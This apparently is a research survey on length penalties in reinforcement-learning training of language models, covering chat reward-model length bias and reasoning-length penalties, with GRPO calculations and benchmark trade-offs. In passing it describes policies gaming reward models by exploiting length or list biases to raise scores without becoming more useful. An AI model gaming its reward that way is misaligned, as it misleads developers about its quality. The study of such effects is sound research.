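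Another approach is to change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Zhao and colleagues cite RRM, a method that uses a causal model of people's preferences to augment the training data so that superficial features are better balanced between preferred and rejected answers. The reward model is then less likely to learn length as a shortcut. This may not work everywhere, since Singhal and colleagues found that balanced data helped on one dataset but not on others.

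### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

A recent method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), changes the form of the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtraction lets a policy make up for a poor answer by keeping it short. They multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length:

trained reward = R × 1/(1 + α × L/L̄)

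L̄ is the average length of the answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1, an answer of average length keeps half its reward, and an answer half as long keeps two thirds. Halving the length from the average therefore adds 0.15 to the reward of a good answer with R = 0.9, but only about 0.008 to that of a bad one with R = 0.05.

Multiplying the reward by a length penalty works only if rewards are positive. A factor below 1 would bring a negative reward closer to zero, so the longest bad answers would benefit most. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the result through a logistic function, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.

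A short trial at the start of training determines α, the strength of the length penalty. The aim is to find the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. For chat, α was only 0.00133, so an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%.

Even a penalty this small can matter, because the logistic function compresses high scores. Suppose an answer of average length scores one point lower than an answer twice as long. If the shorter and longer answers beat the reference answer by 1 and 2 points, their rewards before the penalty are 0.73 and 0.88, and the penalty is negligible. If they beat it by 7 and 8 points, the rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997, and the penalty is enough to put the shorter answer ahead. This fits what Li and colleagues saw during training, when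 answers first grew longer, then shorter as the reward levelled off.

They tested the method on two Qwen3 models without their reasoning mode, using a learned reward model and prompts from Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard-Auto, one of the two benchmarks, doesn't correct for length, while their AlpacaEval scores do:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
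|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Whether ordinary GRPO improved the smaller model depends on the benchmark. It raised the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6 points.

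The claim that GR³ shortens answers without hurting performance holds for chat. GR³ matched or beat GRPO in all four comparisons with roughly half the tokens, even on the benchmark that might have favored longer answers. The table gives one score per setting and no margin of error, so the gap of 0.1 on Arena-Hard-Auto is a tie. The claim is slightly too strong outside chat. On one coding benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 with GR³ and 42.4 with GRPO, and on another it scored 70.9 and 71.1, respectively. These small losses may just be noise.

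GR³ produced shorter answers than GRPO. Compared with the untrained models, though, it left the 8-billion-parameter model's answers at almost the same length and made the smaller model's answers 17 to 21% longer. Like ODIN and the length term used by Park and colleagues, GR³ mostly kept answers from getting longer.

Li and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty only from answers whose reward exceeded a threshold, a chat version of penalizing only correct solutions. At every threshold they tried, the policy's final reward-model score was lower than under GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the starting model's. They blame the abrupt change at the threshold.

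### Who judged the answers

In these experiments, only Chen and colleagues had people rate answers from policies trained with a penalty or a corrected reward, and the raters were eight students. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of their comparisons, and Park and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also used it for theirs. Li and colleagues used only the AI judges of their two benchmarks. Dubois and colleagues used human votes only to check the ranking of whole models.

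Length control removes only one of an AI judge's possible biases. Dubois and colleagues mention two others, a preference for answers that contain lists and one for the judge's own outputs. If a reward model also favours lists, a policy trained on it could add more of them and raise its length-controlled score without becoming more useful. Ratings from people who had to use the answers would be a better test. Sixty prompts per comparison is also a very small sample.

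### Requests that need long answers

A constant penalty per token affects some requests far more than others. With λ = 0.001, the penalties for 30-token and 50-token replies to a simple factual question differ by only 0.02. If someone asks for a comparison of several employment contracts, the penalties for 500-token and 1,500-token answers differ by a full point. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the longer answer then matches the shorter one's total reward only if judges would choose it 73% of the time. A λ high enough to remove chatter from short replies can therefore also make the model leave needed clauses out of long ones.

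GR³ reduces this problem by comparing each answer's length with the average for its own prompt. It treats answers of 900 and 1,500 tokens to one prompt like answers of 30 and 50 tokens to another, because the ratio is the same. But the average reflects how long the policy's answers currently are, which may not be the length the request calls for. If two answers to a prompt have equal rewards before the penalty, the shorter one always scores higher, even if the user asked for a detailed answer.

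Other designs take the request into account explicitly. Zhao and colleagues describe ALBM, a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues that builds on the separation of quality and length and adds a component to analyse the prompt. The general idea can be written as

trained reward = r_Q + w(x) × r_L

where w(x) depends on the prompt x. A request for a full tutorial can have a positive w, which puts some of the reward for length back, while a yes-or-no question can have a w of zero or below. The difficulty then moves to estimating w. If the component mistakes a complicated medical question for a simple one, the policy gets no credit for the length that a proper answer needs.

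Length-controlled AlpacaEval is poorly suited to testing such methods. Its 805 instructions are fairly simple, and it estimates a single effect of length for each model across all of them. A model can therefore score well without reserving long answers for the requests that need them.

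## How are penalties on reasoning length written, and how do they act?

When a program rather than a judge checks the final answer, the reward favours neither long nor short responses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from every response would again let a quick wrong guess outscore a long correct solution. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this, which differ mainly in what they compare a response's length with.

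### Penalties on correct answers

The simplest design charges each correct response for its tokens and gives every wrong one nothing. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

reward = 1 − γL if correct, 0 if wrong

where L is the length in tokens and γ is the penalty weight. Suppose a policy samples four correct responses to one maths problem, of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens. With γ = 0.0005, they earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. A correct response longer than 2,000 tokens would earn less than zero, though, so a quick guess can still win on hard problems.

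Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, rule this out with a bounded penalty:

reward = 1 − α × σ((L − mean)/SD) if correct, 0 if wrong

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are taken over the correct responses to the same problem. The logistic function σ keeps the penalty between 0 and α. With α = 0.2, the four responses receive rewards of about 0.95, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.84. Because α is below 1, a correct response always receives more reward than a wrong one, however long it is. Like GR³, this penalty is based on comparing lengths within a problem, so a solution to a competition problem doesn't lose more reward just because it needs more steps.

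Arora and Zanette argue that shortening responses need not reduce accuracy in a simplified setting, where training can give each problem any distribution over responses and every problem has at least one correct response. The best policy there always answers correctly, because even the longest correct response earns more reward than an incorrect one. But a real model uses the same weights for every problem, so a tendency toward short responses learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones.

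Developers can also penalize particular words in correct answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the reward for a correct response shrank in proportion to its number of words such as "wait" and "actually", which often mark second thoughts. Near the end of training, the model's maths responses averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters differed less, at 0.21 compared with 0.75, so part of the drop in the count came from shorter responses.

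### A limit enforced by truncation

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, keep the ordinary reward and cut the response instead. With B for the token limit,

reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first B tokens, 0 otherwise

They also state the limit in the system prompt. If B is 800, the first three of the four responses above earn 1 and the 1,000-token response earns 0. GRPO then gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each and the last one −1.73, the same as it would get for a wrong answer.

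If every response to a problem exceeds the token limit, they all earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A limit far below the model's usual length would cause this on many problems. Hou and colleagues warn that too strict a limit can seriously harm performance, so they lower it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they consider only the checkpoints whose accuracy on older competition problems has fallen by no more than a tenth, and keep the one with the shortest responses.

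The limit applies only during training. After the last stage, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it averaged 5,631 tokens, down from 15,484 but still far above the 2,000-token training limit. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that the model can still reason at length when a problem requires it. It may also mean that training gave little feedback on such problems, because too few attempts finished within the limit.

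*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a softer version that adds a gradual penalty, like the one in *MAGE*, before the hard limit. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) defend plain truncation and attribute the loss of accuracy it causes to poor optimization, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add the instruction "Think for N tokens" to each training problem, with a random N between 100 and 4,000, and use

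reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − α × |N − L|

With Aggarwal and Welleck's α of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens, a correct response of 500 tokens receives only 0.07, so the policy would do better to keep writing. They acknowledge that this reward pushes the model towards the target even when fewer tokens would do. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so those closest to the target receive the highest reward among them. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target receives less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

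A further stage of training treats N as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × clip(α × (N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. If α is still 0.0003, a correct response exactly at the maximum length gets a reward of 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens under it gets 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens over gets 0.2. Because the reward at the maximum is 0.5 rather than 0, a slightly overlong correct answer still gets more than a wrong one. Beyond an overrun of about 1,667 tokens, both get 0.

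A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the exact-target reward missed its targets by about 3% on average in maths and by 20 to 40% in other subjects. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Korean company NAVER, describes the same training sequence with larger budgets. NAVER trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact target and then about 100 with the maximum, choosing the budget N from five values between 1,024 and 16,384.

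### Length relative to the group

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, ranks each response between the shortest and the longest sampled for the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (L − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A correct response gets this length score. A wrong one gets the score or zero, whichever is lower. If all the responses are the same length, every score is zero. Training then multiplies the length score by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0.

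The shortest of the four responses above is 200 tokens long and the range is 800, so the 400-token response has a length score of 0.5 − (400 − 200)/800 = 0.25. With a length weight of 0.5, its reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125. The four rewards have a mean of 1.031 and a standard deviation of 0.185, which GRPO uses to normalize them into the advantages in the fourth column. The last three columns repeat the calculation with the 200-token answer wrong. The other three length scores stay the same because the rule includes wrong responses when finding the shortest length.

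| Tokens | Length score, all correct | Reward | Advantage | Length score, 200-token answer wrong | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +1.18 | 0 | 0 | −1.65 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.125 | +0.51 | 0.25 | 1.125 | +0.93 |
| 600 | 0 | 1 | −0.17 | 0 | 1 | +0.64 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.52 | −0.5 | 0.75 | +0.07 |

When all four responses are correct, GRPO strongly discourages the 1,000-token response even though its answer is right. When the shortest response is wrong, GRPO slightly encourages the same 1,000-token response, although its reward is still 0.75. The training signal for a long correct solution therefore depends heavily on whether the policy's other attempts succeeded.

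Lowering the length weight weakens the penalty on problems that the policy sometimes fails, but not on problems that it always solves. When every response is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same four advantages as a weight of 0.5. In the mixed group, a weight of 0.01 would raise the longest response's advantage from +0.07 to about +0.57, almost level with the other correct responses.

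*Kimi k1.5* uses a different update, which subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With this update, the 1,000-token response in the all-correct group gets −0.28, and the weight matters. But researchers also use the rule with GRPO, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* does for one of its baselines.

The penalty also stays just as strong when responses get shorter. If the shortest and longest correct responses differ by only ten tokens, they still score 0.5 and −0.5. *Kimi k1.5* leaves the penalty out of the first phase of training, because it slowed early learning, and then applies it at a constant weight for the rest.

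*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes some loss of accuracy to negative advantages for correct answers. Its method raises the advantage of every correct response to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group and caps the advantage of wrong responses at zero. In the table's all-correct group, the advantages would become +1.18, +0.51, +0.51 and +0.51. Training would still favor the shortest response, but it would no longer favor a 400-token response over a 1,000-token one.

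### Why most designs don't reward short wrong answers

Suppose all four responses are wrong, and wrong answers get the same length scores as correct ones. GRPO would give the 200-token response an advantage of +1.18 and the 1,000-token response an advantage of −1.52. The policy would learn to write short responses to problems it can't yet solve, even though a longer attempt may be the only way for it to reach a first correct answer.

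Arora and Zanette's reward avoids this, because four failures all earn 0 and produce no update. The rule in *Kimi k1.5* avoids it only in part. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe the rule as never rewarding incorrect responses for brevity. That is true of the reward itself: at a weight of 0.5, the first three failures earn 0 and the 1,000-token one earns −0.25. After GRPO's normalization, though, the three shorter failures get +0.58 each because their rewards are above the group average, and the longest gets −1.73.

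A length penalty that applies only to correct answers may miss much of the waste, because wrong responses can be much longer than correct ones, as Fatemi and colleagues found. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalizes wrong answers as well, on the grounds that a model shouldn't use tokens on problems too hard for its size. That makes sense if the model will never solve those problems, but training is supposed to change which problems it can solve.

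The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that AutoThink's reward falls with length for correct responses and rises with length for wrong ones, to encourage more thorough attempts at problems the model gets wrong. This could bring back the long, wrong responses that developers want to remove.

The incentive to give up is a plausible but unsettled reason for exempting wrong answers from the length penalty. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites evidence that training is more stable when the penalty applies only to correct answers, but it treats the mechanism as an open question.

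### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

A policy's own success rate offers a rough measure of how hard a problem is, and GRPO already samples the responses needed to estimate it. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use this in their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP):

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − β × L × max(p, 1/K)

Here p is the share of the K sampled responses that are correct, and β is the penalty weight, not the KL coefficient. The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether a constant also divides the length, but β can absorb any such constant. With eight responses, the penalty per token is β on a problem that the policy always solves and β/8 on one that it solves once. The floor of 1/K keeps a small penalty on problems that it never solves. ALP also penalizes the length of wrong answers.

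Xiang and colleagues set β to 0.0000001, so a 4,000-token response to an easy problem loses at most 0.0004 in reward. This is negligible in a group with both correct and wrong responses. When every response is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β, and the advantages depend only on length. This fits the aim of saving tokens on easy problems. But when every response is wrong, the division cancels both β and the 1/K factor, so long failures on the hardest problems would be penalized as strongly as long solutions to the easiest ones, unless the implementation omits the division.

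ALP made a 1.5-billion-parameter model concentrate its tokens more on hard problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of test problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times before this training. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, which has no explicit difficulty term, reached a ratio of 4.57. Xiang and colleagues used published checkpoints with different training histories, so the gap between 5.35 and 4.57 is weak evidence about the penalties themselves. Still, the 4.57 ratio suggests that comparing lengths within each problem may already provide much of the adaptation.

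Tan and colleagues put difficulty into the size of the penalty on correct answers. A correct response one standard deviation longer than the average correct one loses

α × (1 − exp(−α × n))

where n is the number of correct responses in the group. With their α of 0.2 and groups of eight, that is 0.16 if all eight are correct and 0.07 if only two are.

Other methods use thresholds. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces LASER, which the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes as a stepwise reward based on a target length. Its LASER-D variant sorts problems by how many of the k sampled responses are correct, with cut-offs at k/3 and 2k/3. With eight responses, a problem is hard if at most two are correct, medium if three to five are, and easy if six or more are. Each category has its own target length, which the method adjusts automatically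 during training because the best length may change as the model improves.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO-λ, which penalizes length only in the groups with the highest shares of correct responses. This restriction is meant to prevent a sudden drop in accuracy seen early in training as responses get shorter.

### Separating length from correctness

Peng and colleagues argue that combining correctness and length in one reward has two faults. They start from the linear reward for correct answers, 1 − γL. Let p again be the share of correct responses in the group and L̄ the correct responses' average length. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives a correct response the advantage

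(1 − p) − γ × (L − p × L̄)

before any division by the standard deviation. One would expect a comparison of L with L̄, but the formula compares it with p × L̄, which is smaller whenever some responses are wrong. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

In the group where the 200-token response is wrong, the correct responses average 667 tokens, but the diluted baseline is 500. The 600-token response is shorter than the average correct one, yet with γ = 0.0005 the length part of its advantage is −0.05, whereas a baseline of 667 would make it +0.03. Its total advantage is still positive, at 0.20.

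Dilution lowers the advantage of every correct response in the group by the same amount, γ × (1 − p) × L̄, or about 0.08 here. This weakens the overall push towards correct answers but leaves the differences between correct responses unchanged. Peng and colleagues say that dilution makes it harder for the model to distinguish necessary reasoning from redundancy, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

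Peng and colleagues also object that a fixed γ suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is often too weak on easy ones. At γ = 0.0001, a correct 8,000-token solution to a hard problem loses 0.8, most of its reward. A 500-token solution to an easy problem loses 0.05, and halving its length would gain only 0.025.

In one baseline run, GRPO with a linear length penalty shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to grade-school problems by 75%, from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell by five points. On AIME 2025, the same run shortened responses by only 16%. The difference could arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. Easy problems produce many groups in which every response is correct, so the rewards differ only by length.

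The method that Peng and colleagues propose, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates two advantages and combines them afterwards:

advantage = A_acc − β × A_len

A_acc is a response's correctness, 1 or 0, minus the average correctness of the other responses. For A_len, each correct response gets a score s = σ((L − mean)/SD), calculated over the correct responses only, as in Arora and Zanette's penalty. Then

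A_len = p × (s − average s of the other correct responses)

and A_len is 0 for a wrong response. Wrong answers therefore can't shift the length baseline, and the factor p weakens the penalty on hard problems. DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards either.

When β = 0.2 and the 200-token response is wrong, the correct responses of 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens get advantages of about +0.39, +0.35 and +0.27, and the wrong one gets −1. All the correct responses therefore gain probability, and the shortest of them gains most. If all four are correct, the advantages run from +0.07 for the shortest to −0.09 for the longest. A long correct response still loses probability, but its negative advantage is less than a tenth the size of the wrong response's in the first case. Arora and Zanette's update with α = 0.2 would give the same advantages when all four are correct, because the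 two methods differ only when some responses are wrong.

Peng and colleagues removed each part of DDCA in turn, using the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.0% | 4,662 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Full DDCA | 86.2% | 3,248 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| Without difficulty scaling | 86.3% | 3,044 | 21.9% | 8,992 |
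| Length compared across the whole group | 86.5% | 3,973 | 25.4% | 11,111 |

Difficulty scaling appears to matter more for accuracy on hard problems than the choice of which responses to compare. Without it, AIME accuracy falls back to the starting model's level. Comparing lengths across the whole group lowers AIME accuracy by only about one point and doesn't lower MATH500 accuracy. It also leaves responses longer. Peng and colleagues attribute this to dilution weakening the signal for efficiency, but that is hard to reconcile with their derivation, which predicts that dilution penalizes correct answers too heavily.

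The AIME figures are also somewhat uncertain. The exam has 30 problems, so a gap of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, although averaging over 16 attempts per problem reduces the noise. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues varied β from 0.2 to 0.5, and AIME accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1%. None of those runs reached the 26.5% in the table. Training the same starting model without a length penalty gave 25.0%.

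## How much reasoning accuracy is lost when chains of thought are shortened?

In published experiments, one model lost nearly half of its correct answers on a hard benchmark when its reasoning was shortened, while another became slightly more accurate. Much of the difference depends on how much the removed tokens contributed to accuracy relative to the penalty on them.

### A large loss on grade-school maths

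Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model had already learned to write short worked solutions to grade-school math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token whether or not the answer was correct. They tested the model on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, and on three related sets: GSM-Hard, which has harder arithmetic, and MultiArith and SVAMP, which are simpler.

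| Benchmark | Before the penalty | After 30 training steps | After 50 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 tokens | 41.6%, 48.2 tokens | 35.6%, 29.4 tokens |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 tokens | 12.2%, 59.7 tokens | 8.1%, 39.5 tokens |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3 tokens | 92.2%, 27.7 tokens | 83.9%, 17.7 tokens |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1 tokens | 60.7%, 25.7 tokens | 54.3%, 16.6 tokens |

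The reward favored this loss of accuracy. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, a token is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least half a percentage point. On GSM8K, the model used 49 fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 18.3 points (a third), or about 0.37 points per token. The average reward, calculated by applying the reward formula to these results, therefore rose from 0.147 to 0.209.

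Xie and colleagues present this as evidence that penalizing written reasoning isn't enough. Their own method compresses parts of the reasoning into internal vectors instead. But they report only one penalty weight, which was severe for this model. The last stage of their method uses twice that weight, 0.01 per token, and penalizes only correct answers. During that stage, GSM8K accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.5%, and the written reasoning stayed at about 30 tokens. So a high penalty per token doesn't always lower accuracy, although the two runs aren't directly comparable, because the second model could replace text with vectors and had already shortened its reasoning before this stage.

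### A small gain on plot holes

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether a short story contains a plot hole. The stories came from a benchmark whose creators inserted the holes automatically. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.5 in proportion to the response's length.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
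|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 400 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 88.7% | 115 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 91.9% | 17 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning shortened responses by 71% while accuracy rose by 31 points. Adding the penalty removed 85% of the remaining reasoning, and accuracy rose by two stories in a test set of about 62. Because that gain is so small, it is safer to conclude that the further shortening did no visible harm than that it improved accuracy.

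Seventeen tokens of reasoning leave almost no room to compare events in a story of about 900 tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger general reasoner, scores only 63% on this benchmark, so a 7-billion-parameter model that reaches 92% may have learned to recognize traces of the automated edits. If so, the longer reasoning was contributing little, and the result wouldn't carry over to stories with naturally occurring plot holes. Gurung and colleagues tried the penalty only on this yes-or-no task and expected it to be harder to balance on their other task, planning the next chapter of a book.

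### How much of the reasoning was redundant?

The two experiments differ in task, model and penalty, so they can't show which difference mattered. But the Llama model clearly had little reasoning it could drop without losing accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained a version to answer without any reasoning, it scored only 21% on GSM8K, so the Llama model's 78 tokens of reasoning added more than 30 points.

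Models trained to reason at length often write more than they need to reach the right answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, tested three models on the MATH500 problems. In more than half of each model's correct responses, the model continued past the step where the right answer first appeared. In one example, it reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, was not substantially better at avoiding this than the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

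These figures don't show that a developer could safely remove everything after the first correct answer. The count includes responses with only one further step and leaves out responses that ended with a wrong answer. A model checks its work without an answer key, and the same checking may correct a mistake on another problem.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues searched for shorter solutions that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could already produce. The model extended several chains of thought at once and kept those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH500 problems, this search reached 92% accuracy with 2,609 tokens per response, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. When the search ranked chains only by the probability of the newest token, responses shrank to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. So the model could produce solutions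 that were both shorter and more accurate, but finding them depended on how the search ranked chains. The search takes extra computation because the model also generates the chains it discards.

Huang and colleagues then trained models on groups of eight responses, two from a step-by-step version of the search, called SAGE, and six from ordinary sampling. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy from 91.6% to 93% and cut its responses from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B's responses fell from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens with no loss of accuracy. In these runs, SAGE supplied short solutions to which the policy already assigned high probability, whereas a penalty can favor such solutions only when ordinary sampling produces them.

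### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

If long chains of thought contain both necessary and unnecessary reasoning, a weak length penalty could raise accuracy and a strong one could lower it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested this by training a series of policies, changing only how training controlled length.

The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, and also trained the DeepSeek model on programming. It compared five methods on the DeepSeek model for maths. Two had no length penalty and differed only in how they averaged the loss. The other three, each tested at a range of strengths, were Arora and Zanette's bounded penalty, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) and DRPO, which gives shorter correct responses more weight but never trains the model against a correct response. The Qwen models and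 the programming runs used only ALP and one of the unpenalized methods.

The DeepSeek model did best at an intermediate length on all four maths benchmarks, and the same pattern appeared on two sets of programming problems. The clearest case for Qwen3-4B-Base was the 2024 AIME, where its best ALP policy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalized policy scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

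The results for Qwen3-1.7B are less favourable to penalties. Among its ALP policies, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on three of the four maths benchmarks, but the unpenalized policy matched or slightly exceeded those peaks. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A possible explanation in the study is that even the longest responses were too short to reach the peak. A developer who chose a penalty using the 2024 AIME could therefore lose accuracy on the 2025 one.

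*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty per reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a hard math benchmark. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps averaged 53.4% accuracy across benchmarks, using 4,676 tokens. A more selective penalty reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also tested two other explanations for the peak, both on the DeepSeek model. Long responses might have scored badly because they reached the 32,000-token limit during testing, but the pattern remained when the limit was doubled. Short-response policies might have learned less because they trained on fewer tokens, but they still did worse at equal training time, which gave them more training steps.

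Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), a popular method, samples extra responses and trains only on some of them. When the study sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the 8 shortest, average length still grew and ended up higher than in the run without length control. According to the study, this is probably because discarding long responses also discards the long wrong ones, so training never discourages them.

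### The most common answer and a single sample

To explain the peak, the study sampled many responses to each problem and grouped them by final answer. For programming problems, it grouped solutions by their outputs on test inputs. "Mode accuracy" is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. "Mode leakage" is the average share of samples that give some other answer.

Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

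| | Most common answer is right | Samples that give the most common answer | Accuracy of a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 60 problems | 90% | 54% |
| Longer reasoning | 70 problems | 75% | 52.5% |

The last column is the product of the first two, so it excludes any correct samples on problems where the most common answer is wrong. The longer-reasoning policy's most common answer is right on ten more problems, but its samples vary so much that a single response is slightly less likely to be correct than one from the shorter-reasoning policy.

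In most of the study's settings, mode accuracy kept rising as responses got longer, even where single-sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall, and mode leakage rose too. In several settings, leakage was also high for the shortest responses, but mode accuracy was low there because the policy did not yet give one answer consistently.

This accounts for the peak arithmetically, but it doesn't explain why longer reasoning makes the answers more varied. It also means that the best penalty depends on how people will use the model. A penalty that brings the policy to the peak is a clear improvement for a developer who samples one response per question, but it could lower accuracy for one who samples many responses and takes a majority vote. The other accuracy figures in this section are for single responses, so they may understate how much accuracy a system that votes would lose from shortening.

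### Does the loss come from brevity or from training?

In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues blame poor optimization for the accuracy lost with plain truncation. They report that their method, tested on DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and length than methods with more elaborate penalties. They conclude that the optimization algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty. They also found that training on a small dataset cut response length by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks, which they attribute to insufficient data. Selectively merging model weights recovered the accuracy and still left responses 47% shorter.

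Training can also cause a loss of accuracy that only seems to come from shorter reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) trained a reasoning model using ordinary GRPO with no length term, but limited responses to about 4,000 tokens. Responses became much shorter, and later in training accuracy became erratic and declined. To test the limit's effect, the study took correct responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the starting model and cut them off at 4,000. About 29% then failed the automatic check, and most of those had lost only the final answer or the closing steps. A reward based on that check marks sound reasoning as wrong when its ending is cut off.

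In a preliminary run in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, responses got shorter and accuracy fell, again with no length penalty. The fault this time was making many small updates from each large batch of responses, which moved the policy away from the one that had generated them. With one update per batch, responses lengthened and accuracy stayed stable.

These results partly support Liu and colleagues. The main runs in the optimal-length study used the stable setup, but policies under the strongest penalties still lost accuracy, and their most common answers were right less often. The study didn't test the *DLER* recipe, which might have moved the accuracy peak towards shorter responses. Better optimization probably wouldn't remove the peak altogether, since some problems need a certain amount of working.

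The penalty weight also affects how much accuracy is lost. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three weights under two penalty designs and found that larger weights shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, longer responses were more often wrong, but this relationship weakened as responses shrank. The paper interprets this to mean that the penalty first removes redundant reasoning and then starts to remove reasoning that the model needs.

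### Penalizing length only after the model succeeds

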